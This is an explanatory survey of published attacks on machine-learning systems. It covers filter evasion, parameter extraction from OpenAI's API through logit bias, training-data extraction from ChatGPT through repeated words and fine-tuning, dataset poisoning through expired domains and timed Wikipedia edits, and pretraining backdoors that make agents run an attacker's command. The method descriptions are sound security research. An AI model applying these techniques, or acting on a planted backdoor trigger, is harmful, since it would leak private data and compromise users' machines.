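Even some of the five are doubtful. Two described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. In a third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were cases of poisoning. In the clearer one, workers who labelled training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them. They delayed or sabotaged the labelling, which they could do with access to the data and no algorithm.

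Answers to other questions contained more signs of attacks. One respondent had seen users test comments to find out what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then share what they learned. This is a query attack that a group carried out by hand. The respondent mentioned it in answer to a question about a different attack, so the count of five probably misses some cases.

About half of respondents rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and about 17% rated it as high or very high. Those who considered evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that an attacker couldn't reach the data, the attack didn't fit their application, or nobody would have a motive. Grosse and colleagues also asked an open question about the most pressing security problems, and counted 21 mentions of attacks specific to machine learning and 35 of ordinary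 security problems, such as controlling who has access to a system.

Respondents may have been unconcerned partly because they knew little about the attacks. Only 28.7% reported knowing about attacks on machine learning, and those who did tended to be more concerned. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a toolkit on adversarial robustness, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to the whole industry. The survey shows that attacks happen, but five brief descriptions are too few to estimate how often.

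### When is a robust model worth its price?

If such attacks are rare, a company may be better off spending its money on other protections. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, one trained to be hard for an attacker to fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs.

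They use a simple calculation to compare the two. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and A − z the accuracy of the robust one. A fraction p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c, and a successful attack costs a. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, but that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. The expected cost per input is then

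ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + ap

robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ap(1 − A + z).

The costs are equal when

ap(A − z) = c(1 − p)z.

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents on attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds through extra mistakes on normal inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation simplifies to z = pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. This ignores the cost of training it.

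The result changes quickly as attacks become more expensive. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation gives a z of about 8.7 points, so a robust model with only 86.3% accuracy would break even. Raff and colleagues recognise that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover money from an honest customer who got a loan by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

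Few companies know p, the share of their inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest that companies regularly check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which puts a rough upper limit on p. But attackers decide how often to attack, so p can change. If many of them learn that a trick works every time, last month's sample will be a poor guide to the current p.

Many of the alternatives they recommend come from ordinary security. To prevent evasion, a company can require a credit card to sign up, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. To prevent poisoning, it can attach a digital signature to every training example and its label, which reveals any later change. A signature doesn't help against the resentful workers in the survey, who entered wrong labels in the first place. Raff and colleagues say that having several people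 label each example makes it harder for a dishonest labeller to corrupt the data. All of these measures create work for engineers or inconvenience for users.

To test their argument, they reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Three were academic experiments, including one in which a patterned sticker on a hat hid the wearer from face recognition. In three others, outsiders found a weakness and told the owner. In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying Google's search results in Bing.

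Only the eighth was clearly a crime. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI) to pass a government tax office's face check, and took $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues think the office could have prevented much of the fraud by requiring fingerprints, or by registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

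They found a stronger need for robust models in an antivirus product made by Cylance. Researchers had taken the product apart and found text that it associated with trusted programs. When they added this text to malicious files, the detector classified the files as harmless. A sign-up check can't prevent this, because antivirus companies sell to home users, and anyone who buys a copy can study it at leisure.

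The argument that an average company can do without robust models is plausible, but it partly depends on which attacks are counted. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for most firms, and they left out attacks that people carried out entirely by hand. In one such attack, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to post racist messages. Tay's failure supports their view that cheap safeguards help, because a person could have reviewed the new data before the chatbot learned from it. But it also shows that poisoning can do harm even when attackers don't use a method from a paper.

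### Offenders who alter images systematically

Simple changes can still be deliberate and effective. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues studied pornographic pictures that advertise illicit products on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Both platforms forbid such pictures, so advertisers alter them to get past automatic filters. The team collected about 4 million images and built a program to find the altered ones. The program looked for pictures with contact details or a QR code, cut out the people, and checked each one for explicit content. It reported a picture only if the picture evaded at least one of four widely available detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai.

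It found 4,353 images. In a test on 500 images the researchers had already labelled, 91% of the ones it reported were correct, so the total probably includes some mistakes.

| Alteration | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

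Of these images, 35.6% got past all four detectors. The program discarded every picture that all four had caught, so this figure is not the share of all pornographic pictures that evade filters. Still, offenders were circulating thousands of pictures that commercial products missed.

The advertisers also knew their customers' software. Of 1,430 QR codes in the pictures, a common scanning program could not read 595 that worked in WeChat, the messaging app their customers used. Making such codes takes some testing, similar to how researchers look for an input that one system misreads and another reads correctly.

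Yuan and colleagues tested the alterations on 250 ordinary pornographic pictures. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees hardly helped it evade the Google and Yahoo detectors, but rotating it diagonally did help. The researchers suspect the training data lacked pictures at such angles. Green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, probably because red is closest to the colour of skin.

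They also searched their collection for academic-style adversarial examples, with changes almost too small to see, and found none. To check whether their program could have missed them, they made 200 with a gradient method. Yahoo's detector classified all 200 as harmless, but the program found 196. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the offenders probably used a fixed set of alterations rather than gradients. An advertiser doesn't mind if viewers notice the noise, as long as the picture still attracts them, so keeping the changes nearly invisible would only make the work harder.

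The gap between research and practice is therefore narrower than the phishing study alone suggests. Offenders look for weaknesses in image classifiers and exploit them on a large scale. A defence against noise, rotation and covered areas would be useful against these advertisers, but one that resists only invisible changes might not stop them.

### Would better defences change the attackers' methods?

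The small number of known gradient attacks is weak evidence that nobody uses them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why do so?*, a shorter account of their survey, that public incidents give a biased picture because they are the ones that affected the public or happened to come to light. A company may keep an attack secret or mistake it for an ordinary error, as the respondents' doubts about the autonomous vehicles illustrate. Successful evasion is especially hard to count because the victim's detector missed it.

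Most of this evidence is also old. Yuan and colleagues studied pictures from around 2018, and the phishing pages and the survey date from 2022 or earlier. Raff and colleagues published in 2025, but the clearest crime they describe, the tax fraud, was in the news in 2021. These cases mainly involve classifiers, so we can learn little from them about how offenders attack the chatbots and AI assistants that have since become common.

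Easy methods are also attractive only as long as they work. Each of the four detectors in the pornography study missed about 60% or more of the altered pictures, so the advertisers had no reason to learn a harder technique. If the detectors' owners added diagonally rotated and noisy pictures to the training data, some advertisers would have to find something new. They might choose another easy alteration, since embedding one program in another was enough to defeat even the best detector in the malware competition. They would turn to gradients only when finding an alteration by guessing took more work than computing one.

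Raff and colleagues themselves expect this to happen eventually. They warn that if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models, attacks on the machine learning will become the easiest way in. They therefore recommend that companies include robustness in their long-term plans, and that some organisations start now. These include governments, which face other states with the resources to try many methods at once; banks, where a single successful attack can pay for a lot of work; and companies whose models become part of other firms' products, because an attacker who compromises one such model can reach all the customers who use it.

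## What did attacks on commercial language models reveal that experiments on open models had not?

The offenders in the previous section mostly wanted to get something past a classifier, but an attacker can also use a model's answers to learn what its owner keeps secret. Two research teams did this to OpenAI. In November 2023 one published a method that recovered text from ChatGPT's training data, and in March 2024 the other published a method that recovered parameters of OpenAI's language models. Both teams also tested open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so it is fairly clear which findings depended on the commercial service.

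### How output scores reveal a model's width

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 100,000 for GPT-4. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Most of the model's work goes into turning the text so far into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer then multiplies h by a matrix W to get the list of scores z:

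z = Wh.

If h has d entries and the vocabulary has v tokens, W has v rows and d columns. The number d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Companies often keep it secret because it gives a rough idea of the model's total size. Typically, d is much smaller than v. In Meta's open LLaMA models, for example, d is between 4,096 and 8,192 and v is 32,000.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited this difference. Each score vector z is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so all the score vectors a model can produce lie in a d-dimensional subspace, just as all the points on a flat sheet of paper lie in a plane, even though the room around it has three dimensions. An attacker can find d as follows:

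1. Send n different prompts, with n larger than d, and write the resulting score vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Each column is W times a hidden vector, so Q = WH, where H contains the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning the number of its columns that are independent of one another, therefore can't exceed d. With varied prompts it almost always equals d.
3. Compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far its columns spread out in each independent direction. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, and so gives d.

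Computers round their results, so singular values that should be zero come out as very small numbers. The team therefore looked for where the values suddenly drop.

A model with a four-token vocabulary and a width of 2 shows how this works. The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) |
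|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| runs | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| sleeps | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for prompt C equal those for B minus those for A, so C adds no new direction. The singular values of the three columns are about 8.95, 3.99 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the attacker concludes that d = 2. More prompts would not change this result.

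The attacker can also recover W from the same scores, but only up to multiplication by an invertible d-by-d matrix. If he takes the columns for A and B as his estimate of W, he gets WG, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). No query can reveal G, because a model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹h as its hidden vector would produce the same scores, WGG⁻¹h = Wh. With real data, he would collect many more columns and get a more precise estimate from the singular value decomposition he used to find d.

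Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models. For five of them, the width they found was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, they found a width of 757 instead of the nominal 768, and they traced the difference to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

### Getting the scores from a limited interface

No commercial provider that the team knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's programming interface returned log probabilities, and only for the five most likely tokens. But it also had a setting called logit bias that let customers add a number to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep the model from using a certain word. An attacker could recover every score by using the two features together.

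The log probability of token i is

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zᵥ).

The last term is the same for every token in an answer, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log probability from another. Suppose the interface to the small model above shows only the two most likely tokens. For prompt A these are "runs" and "dog", so the attacker can't see the log probability of "sleeps". He adds 10 to the score of "sleeps", and the interface now shows "sleeps" with a log probability of −0.001 and "runs" with −7.001. The difference is 7. Subtracting the 10 he added gives −3, so the true score of "sleeps" is 3 below that of "runs".

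If five tokens are visible, the attacker can use one as a reference and learn the scores of the other four with each query. Learning the scores for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries. To find only the model's width, d, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than d tokens.

Hiding the log probabilities would not have stopped the attack. An attacker can raise a token's score until the model chooses that token, and the increase required shows how far the original score was below the highest one. The team's best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when log probabilities were available.

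### Results, checks and repairs

The team attacked five OpenAI models, the only commercial ones for which it had received advance permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
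| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, and asked the team not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also compared the extracted matrix with the real one, after choosing the G that aligned the two best. The typical error per entry was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix in their tests on open models. They then deleted the extracted data and never extracted W from the other three models, to protect the weights.

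The attack recovered only a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, W would contain 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, or about 0.4% of the total. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers before W, because those layers aren't linear, and expected no immediate practical harm. But earlier attacks that recovered exact parameters had worked only on small, simple networks. Several members of the team had developed such attacks and had considered exact extraction from a commercial model impractical.

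According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with the paper, the researchers discovered their method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the interfaces of commercial language models. They built a working version in November and notified the vulnerable companies in December. After a standard 90-day period Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined logit bias with log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

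An OpenAI customer noticed the change and reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log probabilities. The subtraction above then fails, because raising a token's bias no longer makes it appear among the visible tokens. The change also removed a useful feature for some customers, including this user, who had relied on logit bias to see the probabilities of particular tokens.

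Carlini explains in *Why I attack* (2024) that he told OpenAI first because the company could stop the attack by changing its interface. He also wanted to publish, because the flaw follows from simple linear algebra and someone else was bound to find it. Another person did find it and made it public a week later.

### A second team without the company's help

The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), used the same subspace argument in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 score vectors from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

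They nevertheless estimated the width at about 4,096, which is 2¹², because designers often choose powers of two. Faulty outputs can also only make the width appear larger, since each one may add a direction that the model doesn't have. About 500 of them would explain the difference. The estimate is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Cooperating with OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues confirm their exact figure, but kept them from publishing it. The two teams also tested different versions of the model, which may have different widths.

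Finlayson and colleagues considered the leak more useful than harmful. Each model has its own subspace, which works like a signature. A customer who records it can later detect that the provider has secretly replaced the model, or that a company is selling somebody else's open model as its own. They argued that providers didn't need to change their interfaces, since knowing the width doesn't let a competitor copy the model.

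### What depended on OpenAI's service

Researchers could establish the mathematics of the attack on an open model. They could also imitate a restricted interface on their own computers, as Carlini and colleagues did to measure how precisely each variant of their attack recovered the scores. The defences they propose, such as adding random noise to the scores, can be tested in the same way.

The attack mattered because, by 2023, companies had begun to sell access to language models through interfaces that had both of the features it needed. The mathematics had not changed since 2020. Experiments on open models could not have revealed which features a company offered, that an attack cost $4, or the secret widths of the commercial models.

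OpenAI's interface had a complication that a model on a researcher's own computer might not have. Finlayson and colleagues found that it sometimes returned different log probabilities for the same query, possibly because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. Mixing scores from different copies would make an attacker's calculations wrong, so the researchers used a second token as a fingerprint to identify which copy had answered. This left fewer scores to learn from each query.

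### What has leaked since the repair

OpenAI made the attack more expensive, but customers could still get the information it relied on. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) points out that a customer could use logit bias and see the log probability of the most likely token. That was enough to find the gap between that token's log probability and any other token's, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the gap is between 0 and 100, 20 queries narrow it to about 0.0001. The paper uses such values for a different purpose, which is to reconstruct hidden prompts (the instructions a company gives its model but doesn't show to users).

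Many providers still return log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every model offer on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. Of the 710 offers that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, usually for 20 tokens. These offers are not necessarily vulnerable to the original attack, which also needs a logit bias that affects the returned values.

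Some information leaks even without logit bias. A 16-bit number format can represent far fewer values than a 32-bit one, and every log probability in an answer is a score minus the same constant. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to all the log probabilities, gives numbers that a particular format can represent. A single query that returned 20 log probabilities was enough to identify the format. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. This is a minor secret, but experiments on open models couldn't have revealed this change in OpenAI's engineering.

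*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers given only a model's top 20 scores could predict many details of the input better than chance, including details that the user's question wasn't about. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) describes another way to recover scores through the bias setting, which exploits the limited precision with which a computer adds the bias. Repairs to the interface have closed specific routes to the scores, but researchers continue to find new ones.

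### Why ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing

Language models can also reproduce some of their training text word for word, which may include private information. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much of this text an attacker can obtain without having the training data. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, matched existing text exactly. This threshold is cautious, because when they compared news articles with older training data, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations.

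The researchers began with nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens, then searched the training data for matches. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the generated tokens belonged to memorised passages. Each model produced hundreds of thousands to millions of different memorised passages.

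This was already a surprise, because an earlier attack of the same kind on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 examples. The attack had extracted far more than the researchers could verify by checking outputs by hand with Google, but this became clear only with models whose training data was public.

ChatGPT appeared to reproduce less memorised text. When the team used the same snippets on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, only 0.02% of 50 million tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a much weaker open model. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model without conversational training, reached 0.85%.

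Chat training could explain the gap in two ways. Before chat training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so the start of a memorised page may lead it to produce the rest. A chat service puts the user's words into a dialogue and has the model write a reply, so the user can't simply make it continue a page. Developers also train chat models to give answers that people rate highly and to decline some requests. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the BBC that it had memorised, it replied that the sentence didn't contain complete information. Anyone who saw only this behaviour could reasonably conclude that the training had solved the problem.

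### The text was still there

The researchers found that certain repetitive requests eventually caused ChatGPT to abandon its conversational style and produce text that resembled ordinary web pages. Much of it was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. They suspect that long repetition affects the model much like the marker that separates documents during training, so it starts a new document and ignores the conversation.

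OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team needed another way to recognise copied text. It combined four large public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection, indexed it, and searched it for every output. Indexing and searching took three weeks on one large computer. A long exact match with text from before ChatGPT's release is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the collection doesn't contain everything OpenAI used, so the method misses some copies. When the researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with Google, they found 150 online, but only 70 had turned up in the search of the collection.

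The team spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages. With the new method, ChatGPT produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it did with the older one, and three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. The longest passage, over 4,000 characters, came from a website's terms of service. Others came from novels, poems, program code and research papers. Of 15,000 outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as names, email addresses or phone numbers.

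The total amount of text ChatGPT has memorised is much less certain. A statistical estimate based on how often passages repeated gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. For an open model, the same type of estimate had been far too low until the researchers had extracted hundreds of millions of examples. They therefore think ChatGPT's true total is probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This assumes that its memorised text would continue to appear at a rate similar to that of the open model GPT-Neo 6B.

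Another experiment shows why ordinary testing had missed the problem. The researchers used a standard test for memorisation: they took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced and gave the model each one without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had produced them all before. The related instruct model completed 75%. These passages aren't a random sample of the training data, so 75% isn't the share of that data the instruct model had memorised. But the comparison is strong evidence that chat training had mostly hidden the text without removing it.

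### What an open model would have missed

Experiments on open models had shown that language models memorise text, and that larger ones tend to memorise more. A researcher could also have trained an open model to chat and found that it then revealed less memorised text. But the result would not have shown how well OpenAI's own chat training worked, because the company kept the details secret.

Long repetition also disrupted LLaMA 7B's output, but that model didn't produce training data afterwards. A researcher who tested only LLaMA might have dismissed the behaviour as harmless. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found no other commercial model on which the method worked, so they could only discover the leak in ChatGPT by testing ChatGPT.

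The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, points out that a hundred million people were using the service every week, yet apparently nobody had reported that it could reveal training data so often. Several people independently noticed the strange response to repetition in August 2023, but they didn't realise that some of the text was copied. Recognising this required a searchable collection of web text, which the researchers had from their work on open models. They recommend testing the model before chat training, the finished chat model and the complete service, because a test of any one of them can miss a flaw. Outsiders usually can't test a commercial model before its chat training, since companies rarely release that version.

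The team noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else, and understood on 31 July that the text came from training data. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that OpenAI later treated requests to repeat words forever as a violation of its terms of service.

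The blog post distinguishes between blocking an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. A filter can easily reject one kind of repetitive request, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different request may extract it.

### Memorised text in later models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, supports this warning. It reports that OpenAI had blocked the original requests but that the general problem remained. It also gives a more exact count of 27,171 passages extracted from ChatGPT for the same $200. A similar attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 23 passages for $113. Each Gemini passage cost about $4.90, compared with less than one cent for ChatGPT, so success against one commercial service is a poor guide to the cost of attacking another.

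They also found a second way around the chat training. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. The researchers used this service to make ChatGPT continue text again instead of answering, and then extracted training data in more than 23% of attempts. They could also reconstruct particular news articles and parts of books. They expect this attack to be harder to prevent, because customers pay for fine-tuning to change the model's behavior. Experiments on an open model can show that fine-tuning undoes chat training, but not whether a company's checks on its customers' examples would stop an attacker.

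Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether commercial models would reproduce whole books. Some of them had previously extracted long parts of books from the open model Llama 3.1 70B, so the team mainly chose books that this model had memorised. They gave each commercial model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. If the model refused, they tried many altered versions of the request. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in long, nearly exact passages.

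| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the results don't rank their safety. The book is also an extreme case. The team tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The attacker here also already has the beginning of the text he wants, whereas the repetition attack on ChatGPT produced passages the researchers hadn't asked for.

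The results for the commercial models matter partly because of copyright lawsuits. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two US cases, the judges found that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the companies' models could reproduce their works to a substantial degree. A German court has ruled that both the memorised text inside a model and the copies it produces can infringe copyright, but the decision is under appeal. An experiment on Llama can't show a court what another company's product does, because that product may have filters and additional training that Llama lacks.

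The team told the four companies about its results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

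## What has been found by attacking the data and tools around a model?

The attacks on OpenAI's models in the previous section relied on the models' answers. An attacker can also target the data a company trains a model on, and the emails, calendars and documents the model reads when it works as an assistant. A self-contained toy model leaves out both, because its training set is a fixed file on the researcher's disk and she supplies every input herself.

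### Getting poison into the dataset

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already write to the training set, and examine what damage he can do, whether anyone would notice and how to stop him. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get his data into the set at all. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) promised a poisoning attack "without time machines", since nobody can go back and alter data that others have already collected.

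The attack is possible because the maintainers of very large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. They do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The five billion captioned images in LAION-5B, for example, would take up several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train a model on the images has to download them from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers collected them.

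The published list of image addresses and captions stays the same, but a website's owner can replace an image at any time. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning, because the list's maintainer and later users see different content at the same address. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, so an attacker can buy one and put new images at the old addresses without breaking into anything. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list itself.

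| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

For $60 a year or less, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset the team priced. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and when it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

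The attack matters only if people still download the images, so the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. To exclude ordinary users and search engines, it counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the addresses the team controlled and at least half of the visitor's requests were for that dataset. In six months the team saw more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It answered every request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a false image.

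The researchers tested the poison by training their own model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total). All of these images came from domains that together cost no more than $1,000. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. A second version made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90% of trials.

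They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two of the datasets for domains with both a new owner and changed images. The only match was a domain reseller who had replaced the images with advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and anyone can edit it, but editors often undo vandalism within minutes. A malicious edit at a random time would therefore rarely reach a training set. However, AI developers don't copy the live site. They use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, and a new snapshot of the English edition begins on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copy the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a nearly constant speed, so an attacker can predict when they will reach article i:

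tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′).

Here t₀ is the time the new snapshot begins, t₀′ is the time the previous one began, and tᵢ′ is the time a program copied the article for the previous snapshot. If the program copied an article 5 hours and 20 minutes after the previous snapshot began, it will probably copy it about 5 hours and 20 minutes after the new one begins. Most of the team's predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before the program copies the article stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

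An attacker needs to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before the snapshot, so that editors don't have time to undo the change. Allowing for mistimed edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They based the estimates on records of past edits and made no edits themselves. They don't expect anyone to reach these rates, because Wikipedia would limit or block an account that made so many edits, but earlier attacks had needed far lower rates.

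### What integrity checks cost

Maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The download program recomputes the hash and discards the image if it doesn't match the published one. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the team contacted them. The team also added the check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

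The hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who enforced the check would lose about 62% of the available images to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes either.

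For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors of English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles from edits at random times. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and add the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind the site, acknowledged the vulnerability. All of these repairs change how people store and copy data rather than changing a model.

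### How much poison does a large model need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage, which made large models look safer. The study's largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of its data would take 260 million tokens, which few attackers could write and get into the data.

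Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

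A backdoor that produces gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study didn't test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both a more dangerous behaviour and the later training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that acts for its user by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command that gives the attacker control.

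| Model size (parameters) | Test requests on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The trigger in these tests was text that could occur naturally on the target's computers. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The scoring also favours the attacker, because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count. An agent that misbehaves in 8% of independent attempts would meet that standard about 93% of the time. However, a real agent may meet the trigger many times, and one success can be enough. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

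The largest model's success rate was still above zero when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. That share is about 500,000 tokens, close to the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

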